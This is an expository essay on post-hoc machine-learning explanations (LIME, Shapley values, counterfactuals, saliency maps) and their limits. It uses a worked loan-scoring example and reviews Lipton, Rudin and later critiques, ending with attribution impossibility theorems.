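# Model explanations as estimates: their approximations and instability, and the risk of reading them as causes

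## What a post-hoc explanation is and how it is computed

Machine-learning models are programs that learn their behaviour from past data rather than following hand-written rules, and many are too complicated for anyone to follow. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such a model's output, computed after training and usually with a separate procedure. For example, a bank uses a model to score every loan application and lends only to people who score 600 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 a year and owes £10,000 scores 540. The refusal letter includes a computed one-sentence explanation, "income was the main reason".

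That sentence has at least three readings, and it can be true on one and false on another.

As a claim about the model, it means that changing the income input changes the score a lot. Anyone who can run the model can check this, and it can be true of a bad model as well as a good one.

An explanation showing that the bank's model relies on income doesn't show that every decent model trained on the bank's records would. If rents track incomes closely among the bank's customers, one model can predict repayment from income and another from rent, with almost the same accuracy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in some class whose expected error is at most a small margin $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one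 encounter. They measure each model's reliance on a feature, meaning one input such as income, by dividing the model's error after scrambling that feature by its error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error. Whether every model in the set relies on income depends on the lowest ratio in the set, which an explanation of a single model does not reveal.

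The applicant probably hears a claim about the world, that low income makes people fail to repay. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether a feature helps to predict an outcome from the question of whether changing the feature would change the outcome. Collection notices on a customer's file predict default very well because they result from missed payments, but removing them would not make anyone repay. Schooling, on the other hand, might affect repayment only by raising income. A model that already has income would then gain little from schooling, and an explanation would attribute little of the prediction to schooling even though it is a cause of repayment.

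Sometimes the causal reading is correct. The feature has to be independent of the model's other features and of unmeasured influences on the outcome, according to Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the documentation of a popular explanation package. Checking for unmeasured influences takes knowledge of the subject, and they add that features of interest are rarely that independent unless the data include results from an experiment.

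### Models one can read and models one can only query

Some models need no separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model with three rules that predicts re-arrest from age and the number of past crimes. A reader can follow the rules to the prediction, so the model is its own explanation. A neural network can't be read this way, because even a toy network with two layers of 20 artificial neurons can have 941 adjustable weights, and no single weight means much by itself.

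People usually explain such a model with a second, simpler model that imitates it, or with a set of numbers that summarises its behaviour. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls this post-hoc explanation, and distinguishes it from transparency, where the model itself is readable. Rudin points out that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, one could use it instead of the original. Rudin also notes that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works and not to how the world works, a distinction that the letter to the applicant does not make clear.

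To see what the main methods compute, it helps to have a model small enough to check by hand. Let the bank's model be

$$f(a,b) = 500 + 4a - 14b + 0.2ab,$$

where $a$ is income and $b$ is debt, both in thousands of pounds. For the applicant this gives $500 + 120 - 140 + 60 = 540$. The last term makes income count for more when a person owes more. Nobody needs a post-hoc method for a formula this short, but the methods treat it just as they would treat a model with millions of weights.

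### LIME: a straight line near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of one case. LIME has four steps.

1. Alter the case. For a loan file this means copies with other incomes and debts, for a text it means deleting words, and for a photograph it means greying out patches. The analyst chooses how many copies to make (Ribeiro and colleagues mention 5,000 in one example) and the units of the explanation. The units matter more than one might expect: if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can account for that.
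2. Query the model on every copy and record the outputs. Nothing is approximate here.
3. Weight each copy $z$ by its closeness to the original case $x$, with $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The analyst chooses the distance measure $D$ and the width $\sigma$, and so decides how far "nearby" extends.
4. Fit a line. LIME looks for the linear function $g$ with the smallest weighted squared error, $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$, using no more than $K$ features. The weights of $g$ are the explanation. The analyst chooses $K$, and the line approximates a model that is generally not a line.

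In the bank's model, a line fitted to copies with debts close to £10,000 shows an extra £1,000 of income adding about 6 points. If debt-free copies carry a lot of weight in the fit, the figure falls towards 4, the number of points the same income adds for someone with no debt. Both figures are correct for their neighbourhoods, but the applicant sees only one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may curve so sharply near a case that no line fits it well. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies and showing the result to the user.

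### Shapley values: dividing up a difference

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. In a model explanation the contributors are features, and the total is the difference between the score at hand and some baseline, the reference case or data that the method compares it with. Write $F$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the score when only the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The share of feature $i$ is

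$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in score when feature $i$ joins the features already in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the formula switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, in every order, and averages the change each makes.

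Let the baseline be a person who earns £50,000 and owes nothing. There are four scores to look up.

| | No debt | £10,000 of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income £50,000 | 700 | 660 |
| Income £30,000 | 620 | 540 |

With two features both fractions equal one half, and

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(620-700) + \tfrac12(540-660) = -100,$$
$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac12(660-700) + \tfrac12(540-620) = -60.$$

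The shares add up to $-160$, the gap between 700 and 540, and "income was the main reason" is a fair summary of them. But if we keep the same model and applicant and instead compare the applicant with a debt-free person who earns £35,000, the shares become $-25$ for income and $-75$ for debt, and the main reason in the letter would have been debt.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP family of methods on this rule. Their baseline is the model's average output over a dataset, and their $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$. They also proved a uniqueness result that accounts for much of SHAP's appeal. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, only the Shapley value has all three of these properties: the shares sum to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's share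 never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The theorem determines how to divide the total for a given $v$, but not which $v$ to use.

Exact computation is rarely practical. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software evaluates a sample of them. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's procedures, fits a linear model to the sample much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the solution gives the Shapley values. Most models also cannot run with blanks in their input, so the software fills in an absent feature with values from the data, often as if features were independent. Lundberg and Lee present this as a simplification, while others defend it as the right definition. A cruder shortcut fills in the average value, as if the model were linear.

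### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which input changes would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the case of a person whom a lender refuses at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £45,000. To find such statements automatically they hold the model fixed and search for an altered case $x'$ that solves

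$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-t\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

The first term pulls the output towards the target $t$, here 600 points, and the second keeps $x'$ close to the original case. The search repeats with larger and larger $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target.

The bank's applicant could reach exactly 600 by raising income to £40,000 with debt unchanged, or by cutting debt to £2,500 with income unchanged. Which change is smaller depends on how we measure it. In pounds, the debt change is smaller, at £7,500 against £10,000. Wachter and colleagues prefer to divide each change by the feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation). If that spread is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, the distances are 1 for income and 1.5 for debt, so the bank would mention income in its letter.

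The choice of distance measure can change the explanation substantially. Wachter and colleagues also use a network that predicts law students' first-year grades, and look for the change that would lower one student's above-average prediction to the average. With raw squared distances, the student's earlier grade average drops from 3.1 to 1.5 and the entrance-test score barely changes. When the distances are adjusted for each feature's spread, the grade average stays the same and the test score falls from 39 to 34.

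Counterfactuals have an advantage over LIME and SHAP, because no approximation remains once the search has found one. Anyone with access to the model can enter the altered case and see the decision change. The remaining difficulty is choosing which counterfactuals to report. Several usually exist, the search may find different ones from different starting points, and a letter has room for only one or two. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a varied set. They also acknowledge that their method uses no causal model of how incomes, debts and other factors affect one another. Such models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay reader, and a person checking a file for wrong entries doesn't need one.

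### Saliency maps: the slope at one point

For images, a common post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, a picture of which pixels the output is most sensitive to. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the score $S_c(I)$ that a network gives to a class $c$, say "dog", for an image $I$. Near a particular image $I_0$ they replace this complicated function with a linear one:

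$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Each entry of $w$ is a slope, the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value changes. A single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. They are exact at $I_0$, but using them to predict the effect of any larger change is an approximation. To turn the slopes into a picture, Simonyan and colleagues drop the sign, so the map cannot show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. For colour images, they also keep only the largest of the three colour channels' values at each pixel.

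The same calculation works on the bank's formula. At the applicant's position, the slope is $4 + 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ points per £1,000 of income and $-14 + 0.2 \times 30 = -8$ points per £1,000 of debt. By this measure debt outranks income, the reverse of the first Shapley result. The two results don't conflict, because the slopes give the effect of the next £1,000, while the Shapley values divide up the difference in score between the applicant and a reference person, whose income differs by £20,000 and whose debt differs by only £10,000. A reader given only the ranking can't tell which measure it is based on.

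In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that give each feature a number. They trace differences of this kind to five choices: what a feature's absence means, which reference to compare the case with, which route to take from that reference to the case, which altered copies of the case count as near, and what quantity to preserve when passing credit back through a network. Every method makes at least one of these choices, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no such method is free of assumptions.

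### Intervening on a model and intervening on a person

All four methods involve changing inputs, at least on paper, so in a sense they uncover causes. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. In Pearl's notation, $do(x)$ means that somebody sets a variable to the value $x$ rather than just observing that value. Questions at each level can be asked about borrowers and about the bank's program.

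| Level | Notation | About borrowers | About the bank's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y \mid x)$ | How often do people who earn £30,000 repay? | What do applicants who earn £30,000 typically score? |
| Intervention | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | If a scheme raised people's incomes to £40,000, how many would repay? | If someone typed 40,000 into the income box and left the rest alone, what would the score be? |
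| Counterfactual | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | Would this borrower, who earned £30,000 and defaulted, have repaid on £40,000? | Would this application, which scored 540, have passed with 40,000 in the income box? |

Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Records of past loans are information about association, so they can't by themselves establish what would happen if incomes changed, however many the bank has. That requires an experiment or assumptions about what causes what. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful than most about learning from models. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, they distinguish auditing a model from using it to study the phenomenon behind the data, and they show how to do the latter properly. But without additional assumptions, their inferences about the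 phenomenon are limited to association.

The questions in the model column are much easier to answer, because one can rerun a program with any inputs, as often as one likes. If the program contains no randomness, a rerun answers the counterfactual question too. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate symbols for a person's true features and the inputs to the algorithm. These are normally the same, but they differ when an analyst alters an input. For example, the program may receive 40,000 while the applicant still earns £30,000. We can say that the inputs cause the output without knowing how incomes and debts affect each other in real life, but that output is a score, not a repayment. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) uses the term "model intervention effect" for the change in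 output when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, and warns that this effect does not in general indicate causality in real life.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, also separates the causal model of the world from that of the program, and assigns questions to one or the other. Why most successful applicants are male is a question about the world, and how a network weighs its inputs is a question about the program. An applicant who wants to know how to reverse a refusal needs both models, because she has to change something in her life that changes the program's inputs. Suppose she reads that an income of £40,000 would have been enough, and borrows £5,000 for a course that gets her a job at that salary. Her debt is now £15,000 and her score is $500 + 160 - 210 + 120 = 570$. The bank refuses her again, although the counterfactual was true of the model. The formula also doesn't show whether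 she has become more likely to repay.

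## Lipton's critique of interpretability claims, and the replies

Zachary Lipton argues that research on interpretability seldom asks what people want explanations for. A true statement about a bank's model, for example, may not help a refused applicant get a loan. Lipton made his case in a 2016 workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and revised it in 2018 for *ACM Queue* and *Communications of the ACM*. Researchers repeatedly claimed that their models were interpretable without defining the word. Either they all shared an unwritten definition, or they had no agreed definition and their claims had what the 2018 version calls a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton's reading of the literature pointed to the second, because authors used the word for different aims and for different properties of models.

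### Five aims under one name

The usual test of a model scores its predictions against known outcomes. Someone who sees a good score and still asks for an explanation must want something the score doesn't measure. For instance, an employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. Lipton finds five such goals in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fairness.

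Trust alone can mean several things. If it means confidence that the model will perform well, a good enough score should be enough, and an explanation adds nothing. It may just mean feeling at ease with a model. Or it may mean being willing to hand decisions over to the model. In that case it matters which cases the model gets wrong, because handing decisions over does little harm if the model fails only where people fail too.

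Some people want a model to show them what causes an outcome in the world. Lipton allows only that a model may suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. An explanation can be informative without showing how the model works, as when a diagnostic program shows a doctor similar past cases. People concerned with fairness want assurance that, for example, predictions of re-arrest don't discriminate by race, and an accuracy figure provides little of that assurance.

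Lipton's pneumonia example concerns transferability, the hope that a model will keep working in conditions unlike those of its training data. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death and gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. This matched the records, in which asthma patients did have a lower risk of death. But they had received more aggressive treatment, which is probably why more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care might then give asthma patients less of the treatment that had kept their risk low.

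The 2016 paper states as fact that treatment explains the pattern, whereas the 2018 text begins that claim with "Presumably". The later wording is better because the model would use asthma the same way in its predictions whatever had produced the pattern, and only someone who knows how hospitals handle asthma could suggest a reason. The example also shows how explanations can help. Test patients from the same hospitals would show the same pattern, so a test score would not reveal the problem, but a doctor who saw how the model used asthma would know to ask why.

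Another case is FICO, an American credit-scoring company, which trains its models with logistic regression, a simple method whose weights people can read, and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can still raise their scores, for example by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. The 2016 paper says that such moves do not change anyone's underlying ability to repay. The 2018 text says that they "may fundamentally change" it, which seems to conflict with the conclusion in both versions that gaming may destroy the score's predictive power.

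### Three forms of transparency, and a weight that changes sign

Lipton distinguishes three forms of transparency. Simulatability means that a person could work through every calculation in reasonable time, given the inputs and the model's parameters. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training process. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on previously unseen data, but Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks.

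A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with ten thousand inputs trains predictably, but nobody could work through it by hand. A compact neural network might be easier to follow than a long, unwieldy list of rules. The first of Lipton's four conclusions is therefore that linear models "are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks".

Even decomposability has limits. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. For example, if most vaccinated people are old, and old people catch flu more often, the weight may be positive in a model that has no indicator of old age.

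| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 16% of 800 people | 20% of 200 people |
| Young | 2% of 200 people | 6% of 800 people |
| Everyone | 13.2% of 1,000 people | 8.8% of 1,000 people |

If vaccination is the model's only input, its weight is $13.2 - 8.8 = +4.4$ percentage points, and vaccination appears to raise the risk. If the model also has an indicator for old age, the best fit is

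$$\text{risk} = 6 + 14 \cdot \text{old} - 4 \cdot \text{vaccinated},$$

and the weight is $-4$. The first weight follows from the second: 80% of vaccinated people are old, against 20% of the others, so leaving age out adds $14 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 8.4$ points to the vaccination weight.

Anyone can work through both models by hand, and each weight is exactly the one its model uses. Finding out which weight is closer to the effect of the vaccine takes facts from outside the models. The weight of $-4$ is right only if vaccinated and unvaccinated people of the same age group don't differ in some other way that affects the outcome. In a short follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) argues more generally that people blame the opacity of neural networks for problems that all models of this kind share, and that linear models can't separate essential correlations from spurious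 ones either.

### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

People have none of the three forms of transparency. They can explain their decisions afterwards, perhaps by a process separate from the one that produced them. Some researchers conclude that we shouldn't ask more of machines. Lipton replies that these researchers still ask one another for explanations, and that human explanations draw on robust knowledge of how society and the physical world work. A linear model has no such knowledge, even if its formula is short.

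Lipton sorts post-hoc explanations of models into four groups. One is text. Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions and another to describe its strategy in words, using explanations that human players had given. The second model learns what people tend to say about such actions, which need not be why the first model chose them. Another group is visualisations. Researchers altered photographs to activate chosen parts of an image network, and dog faces appeared in them, probably because the network had learned from many pictures of animals. Lipton also includes explanation by example, which means reporting the cases that the model represents as most similar to the one at hand, much as doctors cite case studies.

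The remaining group is local explanations, such as saliency maps and LIME. Moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map. The 2018 text adds that people mostly use LIME on models whose gradients they could compute directly, and that it is unclear what LIME then provides "besides a noisy estimate of the gradient". This is a little unfair, because LIME with a wide neighbourhood averages over a region, and that average may be useful. Lipton's follow-up question of how anyone can tell which settings are correct without a stated objective is harder to answer.

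Lipton also added in 2018 that the literature "has dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they prefer. At least one paper has since tried to address correctness directly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined quantity, at least for explanations that trace causes through a network's internal parts.

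### When people's approval selects the explanation

Lipton's best-known conclusion is that post-hoc explanations can mislead, "especially when optimized to placate subjective demands". Suppose a developer writes several explanation programs, shows their output to doctors and keeps the one that the doctors rate highest. The ratings depend on the wording and on what the doctors already believe, not on what the model computes, which the doctors can't see. The procedure therefore selects for plausibility and can produce misleading explanations even if nobody intends to deceive. The same explanation could get the highest rating for two models that work quite differently.

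Lipton compares model explanations to the reasons given for hiring and college admissions decisions, where people cite virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" that often disguise racial or gender discrimination. Lipton says that several journalists and social scientists have demonstrated this, but cites only one article, by Yascha Mounk in the *New York Times* in 2014, about Harvard and Asian-American applicants. Leadership is a respectable reason, and an outsider can hardly check whether it was the real one. The comparison is an analogy and not evidence about machine learning. The nearest technical case in the paper is the program that learned from human players' explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people trusted genuine and placebo explanations about equally.

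The warning applies less directly to LIME and Shapley values, because both are calculated from the model's outputs, whether or not anyone approves of the result. But an analyst who tries several settings, such as neighbourhood widths or baselines, and keeps the result that looks sensible has still tuned the explanation to a reader, even if every calculation is correct.

Rudin makes a related criticism of research papers, which usually show a saliency map only for the correct label. Readers therefore don't see that the map for a wrong label can look much the same. In one example, the map for a photograph of a husky highlights the dog's outline, which looks like a good reason for the label "Siberian husky", but the map for the label "transverse flute" is essentially identical.

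### Using a readable model instead

Rudin advises using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Part of the argument is that an explanation that imitates the original model and agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who doesn't know which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. This overstates the difficulty for a single case, since anyone with access to both models can run them and see whether they agree. Rudin also raises a more serious problem. An imitation can match almost every output while using different features, as may have happened in a well-known analysis of the American re-arrest score COMPAS, so agreement on outputs is not evidence about the original model's reasons. Rudin would rather call such imitations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

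This argument is about explanations that imitate the model, and a counterfactual explanation does not imitate it. Such an explanation leaves out nearly everything about the model, so one can call it incomplete but not wrong.

Rudin also argues that opaque models often perform no better than interpretable ones. When the data come in a table with meaningful columns, simple and complex methods tend to perform about equally well. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct the data and discover false assumptions, which improved performance significantly. At the time of writing, Rudin had not come across a high-stakes application that required a black box.

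If that is right, it weakens Lipton's third conclusion, that transparency may conflict with the broader objectives of AI. Lipton worries that developers who build readable models to win doctors' trust may give up accuracy that would have improved care, and that the demand for transparency may be a concession to institutional bias against new methods. Where a readable model predicts equally well, developers can use it without losing accuracy.

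Lipton's first conclusion conflicts less with Rudin's position than it appears to. Rudin too holds that interpretability depends on the domain and has no all-purpose definition, and does not claim that linear models are readable just because they are linear. For Rudin, a readable model is often a short one, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Lipton's counterexamples are linear models with too many inputs, or with inputs so heavily processed that they mean nothing to a reader. In one study of clinical records, Lipton and colleagues could bring linear models close to the accuracy of a neural network only by processing the inputs this heavily.

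Their underlying disagreement is about how often a short model with meaningful inputs can match an opaque one, and this depends on the data. Rudin's evidence is good for loan files and arrest records. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes that many developers see a significant advantage in deep networks for image recognition and translation. Nobody has a list of rules that can do what a large language model does. A readable model also doesn't solve the flu problem, because the reader is guaranteed to see the weight the model actually gives vaccination, but that weight may still misrepresent the effect of vaccines.

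### Explanations as idealisations

The philosopher of science Sullivan (2024) objects in *SIDEs* to Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong", arguing that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists deliberately use distortions, known as idealisations, and Sullivan sees the task as distinguishing these from deceptive explanations.

Fleisher defends LIME against the charge that post-hoc methods supply rationalisations, which leave people with what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". Fleisher reconstructs the charge as an argument with three premises: the explaining model computes a different function from the original, it is imperfectly faithful, and anything with both these defects probably gives no significant understanding. Fleisher grants the first two but rejects the third, because students learn something true from respected scientific models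 that have both defects. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up negligible space and never attracted one another. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food.

In Fleisher's view, LIME's distortions serve the same three purposes as distortions in science. They make the model simple enough to understand. They mark some factors as unimportant by setting them to zero, as the ideal gas law does with the forces between molecules. They also direct attention to the patterns that matter to the user, such as the effects of small changes an applicant might actually make.

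In the bank example, a straight line fitted at the applicant's position is $540 + 6(a-30) - 8(b-10)$, with income $a$ and debt $b$ in thousands of pounds. The true score differs from it by exactly $0.2(a-30)(b-10)$. For people within £5,000 of the applicant in both income and debt, the line is therefore never off by more than 5 points. For someone who earns £50,000 and owes nothing, it gives 740, while the true score is 700. An explanation that stated these limits would deserve the comparison with the gas law, whose limits physicists know well. Nobody can write down such an error term for a large network, but an analyst can estimate the error by running the network on new altered cases and recording how far off the line is.

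LIME's zero weights are more troublesome. Suppose the analyst limits LIME to one feature, and the altered copies typically vary income by £10,000 and debt by £5,000. Income then moves the score by about 60 points and debt by about 40, so LIME keeps income and gives debt a weight of zero. Unlike a physicist, who knows that the zero in the gas law is deliberate, the applicant doesn't know that debt was left out to meet the one-feature limit, and may conclude that it is irrelevant. In fact, each extra £1,000 of debt lowers the score by 8 points.

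Fleisher claims only that nothing in principle rules out post-hoc methods, and admits that they may not yet be well supported in many of their uses, since they often disagree with one another and people can manipulate some of them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that directly readable models are also simplifications, though of the world rather than of another model. It accepts both kinds of simplification provided people have bounded and validated them and stay aware of where they depart from the truth. Its point about readable models is a fair objection to treating one as the plain truth about borrowers. But a post-hoc explanation used to learn about borrowers simplifies a model that already simplifies them, so both steps need checking.

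Andrés Páez also defends approximate explanations, but with a different argument. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), he denies that explanations of AI systems resemble those that philosophers of science discuss. He argues that the aim should be understanding, and that until researchers say what it means for a person to understand a model or a decision, their methods have no well-defined goal. Fleisher offers such an account, on which someone understands a decision if they grasp an explanation of it and can use the causal information in that explanation. We could test this, for instance, by asking a loan applicant which of several changes would get the loan approved.

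The idealisation defence concerns understanding of the model. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) examine whether the same explanations can also give scientists understanding of the world. They assume the best case, in which a model predicts perfectly and an explanation is perfectly faithful to it. Scientists can check the predictions against outcomes and the explanation against the model. Neither check tests how the phenomenon itself works, so even perfect results on both can't show that the model works in the same way. A model that predicts default perfectly could still rely on collection notices, and a perfectly faithful explanation would then report that it does. Oh and Jin do allow the explanation to count as a candidate hypothesis if theory, an experiment or evidence from better-understood systems provides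 outside support for it. Lipton had much the same modest use in mind in 2016.

### Doing without interpretability

In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) agrees with Lipton that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and questions whether we need it at all. She argues that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. In her view, calling the lack of interpretability "the black box problem" mistakes one possible solution for the problem and overlooks the others. For example, a lender worried about discrimination could compare refusal rates and errors across groups without explaining individual decisions.

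Krishnan also separates causes from justifications. In Pedeferri's 2021 summary of *Against Interpretability*, explaining a decision by tracing the path through a neural network is like answering a request for your reasons by describing how your neurons are firing. The description could be completely accurate without showing whether the decision was a good one. Readable models have the same problem, since a bank can follow a three-rule model exactly and have no justification for the rules. But some purposes seem to need an explanation of some sort. It is hard to see how an applicant could dispute a mistaken entry in her file without knowing that the decision depended on it. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

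Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly fifty researchers, go further and call for a move beyond explainable AI. They object to using post-hoc explanations of neural networks and language models to win users' trust, though they accept that the same tools help developers find faults. One of their arguments turns Rudin's point into a paradox. If the explaining model matches the original completely, it makes the original unnecessary. If it doesn't, they argue, the relation between the two is itself opaque and needs a third model to explain it, then a fourth, and so on. The second half of this argument is weak, because an analyst can check an incomplete explanation by running the original model, without needing a third.

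Their positive proposal is stronger. They want qualified experts to verify what a system does and certify it for use, while researchers continue to study the insides of models without presenting the results as explanations of the world. Their precedent is acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades based on clinical trials, although nobody fully understands how it works. That seems right for deciding whether a diagnostic system is safe to use. It does less for someone the system gets wrong, because she can't tell from a good average record whether her own refusal rested on an error.

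The 2018 version of Lipton's paper leaves out a 2016 passage on contesting automated decisions. European rules suggested that people should be able to contest such decisions, so Lipton argued that a useful explanation must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions and offer a way to change the decision if those propositions are false. How anyone could prove an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing" remained an open question. Lipton also complained that almost none of the published work addressed contestability.

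### A stated purpose, and evidence for it

The replies do least to weaken Lipton's remaining conclusion, that claims about interpretability need qualifying. If a model is transparent in one of the three senses, its developers can show this directly. If they offer a post-hoc explanation, they should specify an objective and show that the explanation achieves it. Philosophers who disagree about much else ask for something similar. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, for example, Grote holds that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works for new patients or to help clinicians and machines decide well together.

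By this standard an approximation is acceptable for one use and not for another, and the evidence has to match the use.

| Purpose of the explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Finding faults in the model | Changing the highlighted feature changes the output, and developers find more faults with the explanation than without it |
| Predicting the model's decisions in similar cases | A known error on fresh cases, within a stated range |
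| Telling an applicant how to pass | The model accepts the altered application, and the applicant can make that change without worsening another input |
| Letting an applicant contest a refusal | The explanation names facts that the decision depended on, and correcting them changes the result |
| Suggesting what causes repayment | An experiment, or independent knowledge of borrowers |

"Income was the main reason" would do poorly on most rows. It gives no range or size of change, and it doesn't identify an entry that the applicant could dispute. The bank may find that applicants like the sentence, but that finding would be evidence only of their preference.

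Somebody also has to find out what purpose an explanation should serve. Lipton took the title of the 2017 paper from a common argument for interpretable models, that a doctor just won't accept a bare prediction, and remarked that few of the researchers who repeat it had asked doctors what they want. Some requests may be impossible to satisfy. If people want a lender's software to understand what a loan is and what it means to pay one off, no explanation of a model that only predicts repayment will be enough.

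## What has been proved about reading attributions

Suppose the bank has a single model, never retrains it, and computes every attribution exactly. In one customer's score, income gets +50 points. She will probably conclude that earning a little more would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2022) proves that such a conclusion can be no better than a guess, even though the +50 is correct.

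### One attribution, two opposite slopes

Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for the case $x$ and the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

Some models add up separate functions of single features. A method is linear if it gives each feature in such a model the attribution it would get if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the case, has both properties. So does SHAP, as long as it fills in absent features without regard to the values of the features present.

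For a model of the form $f(x)=\sum_j g_j(x_j)$, the two properties allow only one attribution, $\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)]$. It depends on the value of $g_j$ at $x_j$ and on the average of $g_j$, but not on whether $g_j$ is rising or falling at $x_j$.

The simplest example has one feature and a baseline spread evenly over $[-1,1]$. The models $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=-x$ have slopes of $+1$ and $-1$, but both average 0 over the baseline and both equal 0 at $x=0$. The feature's attribution at $x=0$ is therefore 0 in both models.

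One might object that $x=0$ is a special case, because a person with an exactly average output has no difference to explain. But the same thing happens elsewhere. Take $x=0.5$ and the models

$$f(x)=x, \qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}1+3x & \text{if } x<0,\\ 1-x & \text{if } x\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both average 0 over the baseline and equal 0.5 at $x=0.5$, so any complete method attributes $+0.5$ to the feature in each. A small increase in $x$ from this point raises the output of $f$ and lowers the output of $g$.

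The general argument is similar. One keeps the model's behaviour the same near the case and adjusts it further away until the average reaches the required value. The class of models must be rich enough to contain the adjusted versions, a condition neural networks easily meet, and the baseline must extend beyond the neighbourhood of the case.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. Somebody wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output or lower it. They see only the attributions, and they may use any rule to turn these into an answer, including a rule with some randomness. Let the rule's sensitivity be its lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models where the output rises, and its specificity the lowest over all those where it falls. Then

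$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A person who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" with probability $p$ achieves a sum of exactly 1. Nobody can guarantee more. If a rule answers "rises" with probability $p$ when the attribution is $+0.5$, it is right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1-p$.

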